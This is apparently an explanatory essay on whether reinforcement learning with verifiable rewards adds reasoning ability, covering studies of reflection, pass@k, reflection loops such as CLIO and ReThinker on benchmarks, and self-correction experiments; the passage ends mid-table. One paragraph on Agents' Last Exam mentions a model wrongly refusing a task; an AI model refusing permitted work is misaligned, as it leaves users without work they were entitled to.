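Reinforcement learning may have created the reflection, or it may have amplified something the pretrained model had already learned. According to the supplement, DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a large amount of reasoning text, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before o1 or any other reasoning model whose traces it could have copied. It reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version.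 The gain therefore can't have come from copied o1 traces, but it could still have come from reflection in human writing, such as worked solutions and forum discussions.

The starting model's size also matters. In DeepSeek's early experiments, two models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights failed to improve on the AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion weights or more did improve. Size isn't a strict limit, since Qwen2-Math-7B also improved, though its specialised mathematical pretraining may have helped.

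R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the pretrained model on thousands of readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning. R1 follows instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored lower on GPQA Diamond (71.5% versus 75.8%).

### Reflection before training

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, measured how often a pretrained model reflects without any reinforcement learning. On its own, Qwen2.5 reflected 0.6% of the time, but this rose to 18.6% when it was given reasoning text chosen to trigger reflection. Models trained with RLVR reflected almost every time. Zhu and colleagues also found a direction in the model's internal activity that can be used to raise or lower the rate.

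GRPO can reinforce reflection even when only 0.6% of a model's answers contain it. At that rate, about one in eleven groups of 16 answers will include an example. When that answer is right and most of the others in its group are wrong, it gets a large positive advantage. This makes its reflective words more likely, so the next groups contain more of them.

The result is also relevant to reflection loops, because a loop is a systematic way of prompting, and prompting can bring out a behaviour that a pretrained model has but rarely shows. However, the increase from 18.6% to almost 100% is in how often the model reflects, and doesn't measure how often the reflection finds a real mistake.

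### Does training add new abilities?

Researchers have argued since 2025 over whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If each answer has an independent probability $p$ of being right,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If training raises its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) from 1% to 80%, pass@256 rises only from 92% to nearly 100%.

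Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models won when each had one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the untrained ones caught up and then overtook them. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics and tested it on 821 new problems from the same collection:

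| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 nearly tripled, but by the end of training the model could no longer solve about 40 of the problems within 256 attempts. With many attempts, the same pretrained model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. A version that other researchers had trained with RLVR solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes good reasoning easier to sample but does not add reasoning that the pretrained model lacked. Distillation, or fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's reasoning traces, did widen the range of problems the model could solve.

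If a pretrained model can already reach most of the solutions, a reflection loop might find them without any training. But a high pass@256 shows only that, for most problems, at least one of 256 answers is right. The loop has to return a single answer without being told which ones are right.

Pass@k also counts lucky guesses, which are possible on AIME because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues therefore checked some of the reasoning by hand. They could judge six of the hardest AIME problems that the pretrained model solved, and five of those had at least one sound solution. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern as mathematics.

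An example from Yue and colleagues shows how difficult this checking is. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The pretrained model reaches a negative number, writes that there must be an error, tries another approach, fails again, and finally gets the correct answer, 73. Yue and colleagues present this response, hand-picked from 2,048 samples, as sound reasoning with genuine reflection. But in the last calculation the model adds the four ownership totals to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and subtracts 805 instead of 905, and the two errors cancel.

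Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that much of the pretrained models' apparent recovery comes from right answers with faulty reasoning. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They tested a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights before and after RLVR. The pretrained model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is stronger because that exam came out after the pretrained model's training data ended.

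They also offer a mathematical reason why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of a model's answers with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does. ($\beta$ here has nothing to do with the penalty in GRPO.) In a large group, the average advantages are

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for sound reasoning, and } \ \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for unsound}$$

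where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 20% of the reasoning is sound, and sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 30%, these come to about +0.97 and −0.24. Training then favours sound reasoning even though no one has checked it. The proof requires $\alpha$ to exceed $\beta$. Where a bad shortcut happens to give right answers more often, training will reinforce the shortcut. In their own training run, a substantial share of the right answers to easy questions still had flawed reasoning after the model was getting nearly all of those questions right.

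Wen and colleagues' evidence is narrower than their title suggests. The advantage was unclear on two easier mathematics tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on a test with many physics problems. An AI model with 8 billion weights judged the reasoning because there were too many long solutions to check by hand. Wen and colleagues ran this judge several times on each solution and inspected some of the hardest cases themselves. But the judge had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, so it may rate reasoning written in that style more highly.

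### Newer evidence on the dispute

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the fall in pass@256 that doesn't assume training adds nothing. Most RLVR training goes to problems the model can already solve. If the model answers a problem correctly one time in eight, its estimated pass@256 on that problem is already within about $10^{-15}$ of 1. More training on that problem can't widen the range of problems the model can solve, but it does make the model's answers less varied, which hurts its performance on other problems. In the paper's training run, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

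Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the pretrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of these early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number that it could solve before. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the pretrained model's score. This is good evidence against a fixed ceiling, since the same kind of training raised or lowered pass@256 depending on which problems it used.

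*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR strengthens simple skills until the model can combine them into solutions it could not produce before, which would make both camps partly right. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the pretrained model gets each one right 60% of the time. It has less than a 1% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 12% of the time in a single attempt, even though none of the individual steps is new to it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that RLVR improves selection where a model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

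Studies of what changes inside the models disagree as well. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with one billion weights through 13 stages of RLVR on school arithmetic. They planted errors in its solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers' scores stayed flat, between 0.80 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the model's first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They conclude that training changed how the model gives its answer but not how it represents a mistake internally.

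That gain is small, so there may have been little internal change to find. Their first measurement also came after 200 steps of training, so it would miss any earlier change. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), by contrast, identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were indistinguishable from zero in the first few stages of training and clearly present by the end. The two results are compatible, because the signal for arithmetic errors could stay unchanged while new features develop elsewhere.

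### Where the gain comes from

Even if training adds real ability, the reflection that appears with that ability may not be its cause. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this by separating a reasoning model's first possible answer from everything it writes afterwards, which they count as reflection. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. A language model marked every line that stated a possible answer, and people who checked 426 of these marks agreed with 94% of them.

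More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. DeepSeek's R1-0528 model wrote an average of 7,189 tokens to reach its first answer and 3,114 more afterwards, which raised its accuracy from 89.1% to 90.6%. Qwen3-8B improved the most, from 81.2% to 84.7%. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection might have been more useful.

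The 2% figure understates the benefit of reflection because most first answers were already right. Qwen3-8B got 18.8% of its first answers wrong, and reflection recovered a net 3.5 points, or nearly a fifth of those errors. For R1-0528, the share was about a seventh. But reflection uses roughly 30% of the tokens. Kang and colleagues built a system that cuts Qwen3-8B's reflection short, which reduced token use by 24.5% and accuracy by 2.9 points.

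Kang and colleagues then asked how reflection in training data affects a model. They took traces in which the correct answer appeared more than six times and cut them off after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each of the six resulting training sets had 28 million tokens, so the set with the shortest traces covered 6,754 problems and the set with the longest covered only 3,405. They fine-tuned two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on each set.

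The longest traces gave the best results, despite covering half as many problems. With traces from Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 4.05 percentage points higher than with the shortest traces. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and correction afterwards for only 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, with 2.65 from first answers and 1.15 from correction. Reflection in the training data therefore mostly taught the models to get the answer right the first time. Kang and colleagues suggest that traces with more reflection show several ways of solving the same problem, which would help on new problems, but they didn't test this explanation.

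Because those experiments used fine-tuning, two published models were also compared before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in a 7B model and 4.6 points in a 32B model. The accuracy added by later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

In these models, training mainly improved the first full answer, which is a problem for the idea that a reflection loop reproduces what reasoning training does. A loop that drafts, criticises and revises starts from the frozen model's first answer, so any accuracy it gains has to come after that answer, where training added very little. A loop that explores several branches before settling on an answer, as CLIO does, has more ways to improve the first answer.

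The definition of reflection limits this conclusion. Kang and colleagues count everything before a model first states an answer as part of its first try, even if the model catches a mistake along the way. In R1-Zero's "aha moment", for example, the model goes back to the start before it has a solution. Some of the improvement in first answers could therefore come from better checking before the answer, which their method can't separate from better reasoning in general.

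Training a model on more examples of successful correction didn't help either. Kang and colleagues built five training sets from the same 6,000 or so problems, varying the share of traces that corrected a wrong answer from none to all. Accuracy stayed between 25.6% and 27.3% for Llama and between 43.1% and 44.8% for Qwen, with no upward trend. After a wrong answer, the chance that the next one was right stayed around 4% to 6%.

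An earlier method, SCoRe, rewards correction directly. The model answers a question and then revises its answer without external feedback. Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in 2024 in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They found that simply rewarding both attempts could teach the model to give its best answer first and then change almost nothing, much like the confirming reflections that Kang and colleagues later measured. To avoid this, SCoRe first trains the model to improve its second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's behaviour. It then rewards both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

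## Results on science questions reported by the loops' builders

Most of the evidence that a reflection loop can match reasoning training comes from the people who built the loops. In the best-known test, on 152 HLE questions in biology and medicine, Cheng and colleagues found that their loop, CLIO, raised GPT-4.1's correct answers from 13 to 34. OpenAI's o3 answered 17 correctly at low effort and 21 at high effort.

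### CLIO on Humanity's Last Exam

Cheng and colleagues divide the questions into 13 subjects. CLIO's whole lead over o3 comes from the three largest: general biology, genetics and ecology.

| System | All 152 questions | Biology, genetics and ecology (78) | Other ten subjects (74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13 (8.6%) | 5 | 8 |
| o3, low effort | 17 (11.2%) | 5 | 12 |
| o3, high effort | 21 (13.8%) | 8 | 13 |
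| GPT-4.1 with CLIO | 34 (22.4%) | 22 | 12 or 13 |

In the other ten subjects, CLIO and o3 scored about the same. In microbiology and biophysics, CLIO got one answer right where GPT-4.1 alone got two. Genetics accounts for seven of the 13 questions in CLIO's lead. o3 got none of the 27 genetics questions right at high effort but two at low effort, so its high-effort score may have been bad luck. CLIO's subject scores add up to 35, one more than the published total, so the paper's figures contain an error, but it is too small to affect the comparison.

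CLIO's 34 right answers come from its strongest setting, which merges several runs in a belief graph. Microsoft reports that the recursion alone added 5.92 percentage points to GPT-4.1's score, or nine of the 152 questions, and that combining runs added another 7.90 points, or 12 questions. Without combining runs, CLIO therefore got 22 right, against o3's 21.

Cheng and colleagues didn't combine several runs of o3 in the same way. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 gained nine points on the AIME from majority voting, so o3 might well have gained here too. With one run each, the only like-for-like comparison in the paper, CLIO and o3 tie. A tie is still notable for a model with no reasoning training, but even one CLIO run can involve dozens of calls. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that CLIO needs "considerable computational resources" but don't say how much computing it used. Other researchers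 have since compared loops and reasoning models at equal cost.

The paper also gives no significance test for the lead over o3, but its totals are enough for a rough one. Treat the two sets of answers as independent samples. With 55 right answers out of 304 in total, the pooled accuracy is 0.181, and the gap in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{0.2237 - 0.1382}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.181 \times 0.819 / 152}} \approx 1.94$$

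This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, meaning that if the two systems were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in 20. By the same calculation, CLIO's gain over GPT-4.1 alone has a p-value of about 0.001, so chance is a poor explanation. The gain from the recursion alone, from 13 to 22, has a p-value of about 0.11.

CLIO and o3 answered the same questions, so a better test would be a paired one, which counts only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. Cheng and colleagues don't publish answers question by question, but the subject scores imply that a paired test would give a p-value between about 0.01 and 0.1, depending on how much the two sets of right answers overlap. CLIO's lead over o3 is probably real for the systems as tested, but the evidence is not strong.

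Cheng and colleagues also ran CLIO five times and found that its score varied less than o3's. This makes it less likely that CLIO's lead came from a lucky run. The repeated runs can't show whether the lead would hold on other questions, and the paper doesn't say which run produced the 34.

A further experiment repeated only the eight immunology questions, five times each. CLIO with GPT-4.1 averaged 22.5%, or nine right answers out of 40. The sample is still only eight questions, though, and a system that gets two of eight right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere between 7% and 59%. The repeats also seem to have tested only part of CLIO, since Cheng and colleagues describe querying each question's finished graph several times rather than rebuilding it each time.

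Microsoft used the same eight questions to argue that CLIO works with any model. It reports that CLIO improved GPT-4o's immunology score by 13.6% and brought it level with the best reasoning models, but doesn't give the counts behind the 13.6%. In the main test, o3 got one of the eight right at either effort setting, so a model could match it with one correct answer.

### Why this exam suits a reflection loop

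HLE unusually favours any method that changes a model's answers. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that the organisers tried each text-only question on six models, including GPT-4o and o1. They accepted a question with an exact answer only if all six models failed, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one succeeded. GPT-4.1 and o3 come from the same developer as four of those six models and probably share some of their mistakes.

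As a result, a loop around GPT-4.1 started with 139 wrong answers that it could fix and only 13 right ones that it could spoil. A loop that fixed 15% of wrong answers and spoiled 30% of right ones would raise the number of right answers on these questions from 13 to about 30. On an easier test of the same length, where the model started with 122 right answers, the same loop would lower the total to about 90. CLIO's gain on HLE is therefore weak evidence of how often it spoils right answers. For a scientist whose questions are mostly within the model's ability, that rate may matter more than the gain.

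The organisers also asked models to state their confidence and compared it with how often their answers were right. The root-mean-square gap was 89 percentage points for GPT-4o and 83 for o1. The organisers don't list GPT-4.1. If its gap is similar, the model's confidence was a poor guide when CLIO used it to decide which reasoning to keep. This could be one reason why combining several runs improved results more than the recursion did.

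Cheng and colleagues also report results with other models. CLIO combined GPT-4.1 with o3 to answer questions that o3 alone had failed, and it solved new biology questions with Microsoft's Phi-4. With xAI's Grok-4, it solved an additional molecular biology question more than half the time. These results are encouraging but hard to interpret without full scores. On a hard exam, a model that tries again will usually get a few new questions right by chance, and it may miss others that it had answered correctly before.

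### Errors in the answer key

Some of HLE's official answers are wrong. In July 2025, shortly before CLIO appeared, the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit of 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), FutureHouse used a literature-searching AI system and independent experts. It found that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% or so depended on interpretation.

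Ríos traces the problem to how the organisers selected questions. If the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the true answer appears to fail, and the question passes the difficulty check. A small share of errors among the submissions can therefore become a large share of the exam. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models correctly answer 80% of the others. Out of every 100 submissions, the check would remove 76 sound questions and keep 19. It would also keep all five faulty questions if no model matched their wrong official answers. About a fifth of the remaining questions would then be faulty.

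Human review didn't reliably catch these errors. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy. The organisers confirm that reviewers weren't expected to verify every solution.

The organisers, however, dispute the size of the problem. From their own audits, they estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. For biology, chemistry and health, a review with several experts per question put the figure at about 18%, or 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The 25% figure is close to FutureHouse's result. The organisers argue that one reviewer can easily miss a decades-old paper that settles the answer. They add that some questions draw on contributors' unpublished laboratory experience,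 which a literature search can't confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

At the lower estimate of 18%, experts would dispute about 27 of CLIO's 152 questions, twice the size of its lead over o3. At FutureHouse's rate, they would dispute about 45. These errors don't necessarily favour either system. Most of them probably lower both scores, because a correct answer earns nothing if the answer key is wrong. But a system could also gain by making the same mistake as the question's writer. The best check would be to score both systems again on questions with verified answers, which Cheng and colleagues haven't reported doing.

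FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions called HLE Bio/Chem Gold. HLE's organisers rewarded people who reported errors, removed questions whose answers were easy to find online, and announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will correct and extend regularly. Scores from different versions aren't directly comparable.

Scores on the exam have also risen far above those in the CLIO test. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. CLIO scored its 22.4% on a different set of questions and without tools. The public questions have been available since early 2025, so newer models may have been trained on some of them. If experts would dispute 15.4% of the answers, a perfect expert would score only about 85%, which leaves the leading models little room to improve on the exam.

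### ReThinker: a loop with tools and several candidates

*ReThinker* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher HLE score, 52.2%, for a loop built at Huawei with Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the underlying model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38.3% using tools without the loop. The test used 2,158 text-only questions from all subjects, including 222 in biology and medicine, 70 more than in the CLIO test. Cheng and colleagues don't explain why the CLIO test had fewer of these questions, but none of their 13 subjects is clinical medicine, which may account for some of the difference.

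ReThinker works in three stages:

1. **Solver.** Several copies of the model work on the question separately, with web search, a web page reader and Python. Each then gets its own final answer back and tries the question again.
2. **Critic.** For each attempt, the model condenses the reasoning into its main steps, its answer and a list of points to improve. It then uses these to produce a revised answer.
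3. **Selector.** The model chooses among the revised answers over several rounds. The program changes their order each time, because models tend to favour certain positions in a list.

The selector also uses perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model was while writing the explanation for its choice. For an explanation of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_t\right)$$

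A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. High perplexity triggers more rounds of selection, and the model receives its earlier choices and their perplexities.

All of this is prompting and can be done with a frozen model, but the paper also describes a way to train models for the task. Starting from 230 general phrases such as "natural selection", a set of AI agents writes expert-level questions and records attempts to answer them. Another model removes attempts that end in a wrong answer, and the rest become data for fine-tuning. Google doesn't release Gemini's weights, so the 52.2% presumably comes from prompting and tools alone. A version with Huawei's own model, OpenPangu-72B, scored 33.1%. The paper gives no score for that model without the loop or before fine-tuning, so this result doesn't show how much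 of the score came from the loop and how much from fine-tuning.

The gain with Gemini is too large to be luck over 2,158 questions, but its cause is less certain. ReThinker makes several attempts where the baseline makes one, and it searches the web repeatedly, so it gets more external feedback as well as more reflection. HLE's questions and answers are public, so a search may occasionally find the answer itself. On two other tests of about 100 questions each, where Gemini already scored 79% and 87%, the loop added only about three points, or about three questions per test.

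Tang and colleagues' test of the individual stages helps show where the improvement comes from. It used OpenPangu throughout, with five attempts at each of 500 HLE questions. After the solver stage, at least one of the five answers was right for 39.4% of the questions. After the critic stage, this rose to 43.2%, or 19 more questions. The list of points to improve was useful, since a critic that saw only the final answer reached 40.4%.

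The selector then returned the right answer for 30.6% of the questions, or 71% of those for which a right answer was available. It had started at 28.2%. The extra rounds gained six questions, and the perplexity scores and the reordering gained three each.

The figures also allow an estimate of a single attempt's accuracy. Among questions with at least one right answer, an average of 2.1 of the five answers were right after the solver stage and 2.6 after the critic stage. Across all 500 questions, an average attempt was therefore right about 17% of the time before criticism and 22% afterwards. Criticism with tools added about six points, and choosing among five answers added about eight more. CLIO gained similar amounts, with 5.92 points from recursion and 7.90 from combining runs. In both systems, more than half of the gain came from having several attempts. Tang and colleagues don't report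 how well majority voting would have done with the same five solver answers, so their test can't show whether the critic was worth adding.

### CLIO on Agents' Last Exam

Microsoft's newer test of CLIO uses practical tasks instead of exam questions. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes these tasks, which are professional projects contributed by more than 250 experts. The full public set has 152 tasks, coincidentally the same number as in CLIO's HLE test. An AI system works for up to five hours on a virtual computer with professional software and produces an output such as a spreadsheet or a set of genetic variants. A program then compares the output with a reference that the system can't see.

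Each task gets a score between 0 and 1, so a system can earn partial credit. Many tasks also have a condition that the work must meet to score anything. For example, instructions for a cutting machine get zero if the tool would collide with the workpiece. A separate pass rate counts only tasks with full marks, and it is usually much lower than the average score. On the easiest group of tasks, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex program averaged 64.7% but had a pass rate of 38.1%.

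Codex is a harness, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Microsoft has built CLIO into Discovery Engine, its harness for scientists. In *Adaptive by Design* (2026), Microsoft compares Discovery Engine's scores in three scientific fields with the best published score from any other harness. The table also shows how many tasks each lead represents, based on the number of tasks that Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists for a later version of the exam.

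| Field | Discovery Engine with CLIO | Best rival | Lead in points | Tasks in v1.1 | Lead in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and medicine | 61.6% | 57.2% (Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol) | 4.4 | 19 | 0.8 |
| Physical sciences | 75.2% | 66.6% (Claude Code with Opus 5) | 8.6 | 14 | 1.2 |
| Life sciences | 64.6% | 60.8% (Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol) | 3.8 | 12 | 0.5 |

The version Microsoft used may have had a few more or fewer tasks in each field, but each lead still amounts to roughly one task or less. Microsoft calls these scores Pass@1, but they are averages that include partial credit, and it doesn't give the pass rates.

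Chance could explain leads of this size. When Sun and colleagues ran the same system three times, its average score on a group of 38 to 67 tasks typically had a standard deviation of one to three points. With about 15 tasks, the standard deviation would be about twice as large if luck on one task is independent of luck on another. The leads in medicine and life sciences are within that range. Finishing ahead in all three fields is somewhat stronger evidence than any single lead.

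This test also differs from the one on HLE in the models it uses. GPT-4.1 had no reasoning training, but the new test's default model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its rival, Opus 5, are both reasoning models. The test can therefore show whether CLIO adds something to reasoning training, but not whether it can replace it. Another difference is that the tasks provide plenty of external feedback, because software returns errors and results.

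Discovery Engine had another advantage, since it could switch to a different model when the default one did badly or wrongly refused a task. The physical sciences results suggest how much this might matter. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.9%, 18.3 points below Discovery Engine, while Claude Code with Opus 5 scored 9.7 points more than Codex without using CLIO. If a system refuses one of 14 tasks and a second model earns 75% on it, switching models raises the average by more than five points without any reflection.

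Sun and colleagues' results also suggest that the model matters more than the harness. Pass rates ranged from 19.1% to 24.0% when they ran GPT-5.5 in different harnesses, and from 4.3% to 21.1% when they ran different models in the same harness. They estimate that the choice of model accounts for about three times as much of the spread as the choice among well-made harnesses. Newer models have since made gains as large as Microsoft's without a new harness. Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard for the first version of *Agents' Last Exam* lists scores across all fields of 55.9% for Opus 5 and 63.2% for its successor, Opus 5.5, both in Claude Code.

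Microsoft says that CLIO explores each task in several independent ways within the five hours and merges the results. In a separate announcement, Microsoft attributes the result to this kind of adaptive reasoning. That may be right, but Microsoft gives no score for Discovery Engine with the same models and CLIO switched off. It also gives no costs, so readers can't tell how much extra computation the parallel attempts used.

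### What a builder's benchmark can establish

GPT-4.1 answered 13 of these questions correctly on its own and 34 with CLIO, a program built around it. Builders' benchmarks are useful for showing that something is possible, and before CLIO it wasn't obvious that such a program could help this much. The gain is large enough to be hard to dismiss, even with errors in the answer key.

A benchmark is less reliable for comparing a loop with its rival, because the loop's builder chooses the questions and the settings for both. CLIO has at least four adjustable numbers, and Cheng and colleagues don't give the values they used on HLE or say how many combinations they tried. Trying several combinations and reporting the best can produce an impressive score by itself. If ten versions of a loop each had an 18% chance of answering any given question correctly, the best of the ten would score about 23%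 on average over 152 questions. There is no evidence that Cheng and colleagues chose their settings this way. A builder can rule this out by fixing the settings first and then testing on new questions, such as those in HLE's private set.

Even a fair comparison between complete systems can't show that reflection caused the improvement. CLIO and ReThinker criticise their answers, but they also make more attempts and choose among them, and ReThinker looks up information. To isolate the effect of criticism, researchers have to keep the model, the information and the number of attempts the same, and change only whether the model reviews its work.

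## Controlled experiments on whether models can correct themselves

In 2023, Huang and colleagues repeated tests on which earlier studies, including Reflexion, had reported gains from reflection loops. Those loops checked each answer against the correct one to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues ran the tests with this check and then without it, so that the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table shows two of the tests, GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

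| Model and test | First answer | Up to two rounds, with the check | Two rounds, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When a model retries only the answers that a check against the answer key marks wrong, the check alone can produce most of the gain in accuracy. With this check, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Each question has five options, so randomly guessing among the untried ones would fix half of the initial errors in two rounds and raise accuracy to 87.9%.

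Without a check against the correct answers, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones on GSM8K than wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct. The drop in accuracy varied with the model and the wording of the prompt. A neutral request to verify the answer lowered GPT-4-Turbo's score by half a point on each test after two rounds, but it lowered Llama 2's score on GSM8K by about 20 points.

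Huang and colleagues also found that some loops had looked effective because the first prompt was poor. In one of Self-Refine's tasks, the model had to write text containing all the words in a given list. With Self-Refine's own prompts, the loop raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they moved the fuller instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8 and the loop lowered it to 75.1. They also tested a debate in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers. After nine responses, the debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while majority voting over nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

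In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked research published up to May 2024 for the same faults. They argue that a fair test has to start from the best answer the model can give with the resources available. If a loop searches the web only when it criticises a draft, for example, any improvement may come from the search rather than the criticism. They found no major study in which a prompted model had corrected itself under fair conditions on general tasks. Models could usually revise an answer well if they received reliable feedback, but they couldn't produce that feedback themselves.

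The exceptions were tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can then answer a separate question about where each person was born. The Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) method works this way.

### One model drafting, criticising and revising

Those findings are about models from 2023 and early 2024. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on tasks chosen to give self-correction a good chance of working. Each of five models drafted an answer and then revised it without tools, labels or other models. On the harder question sets, the model also wrote a separate critique before revising. The temperature was zero throughout.

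The easiest answers to check came from Boolean satisfiability (SAT), a type of logic puzzle. The model has to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. For example:

$$(x_1 \lor \neg x_2) \land (x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\neg x_1 \lor \neg x_3)$$

Here $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". Setting $x_1$ and $x_2$ to true and $x_3$ to false satisfies all three clauses, as anyone can confirm by reading them. Finding a solution is much harder, because even 20 variables allow more than a million combinations.

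BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) has 23 kinds of reasoning task, some of them multiple-choice. Stav and colleagues took 200 text-only multiple-choice questions from HLE. The table gives accuracy before and after revision.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple-choice | HLE, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
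| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

Gemini Pro refers to Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the first three columns and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last, because Google withdrew the preview partway through the study. It was the strongest model and gained the least. It had little room to improve on SAT and BBEH but plenty on HLE.

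The SAT results show that intrinsic self-correction can work. Revision fixed about half of Mistral's wrong answers and larger shares of the other models', while at most 2.1% of all puzzles went from right to wrong. But only the revision prompt included an instruction to check the assignment clause by clause. The first prompt included only an instruction to find an assignment that satisfied every clause, so adding the checking instruction there might have produced some of the gain. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare revision with using the same amount of computation for several fresh attempts.

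Revision did much more damage on HLE. Stav and colleagues sort every question into one of four outcomes, shown here as percentages of all questions. The last column, calculated from theirs, gives the share of originally right answers that revision made wrong.

| Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Stayed right | Stayed wrong | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
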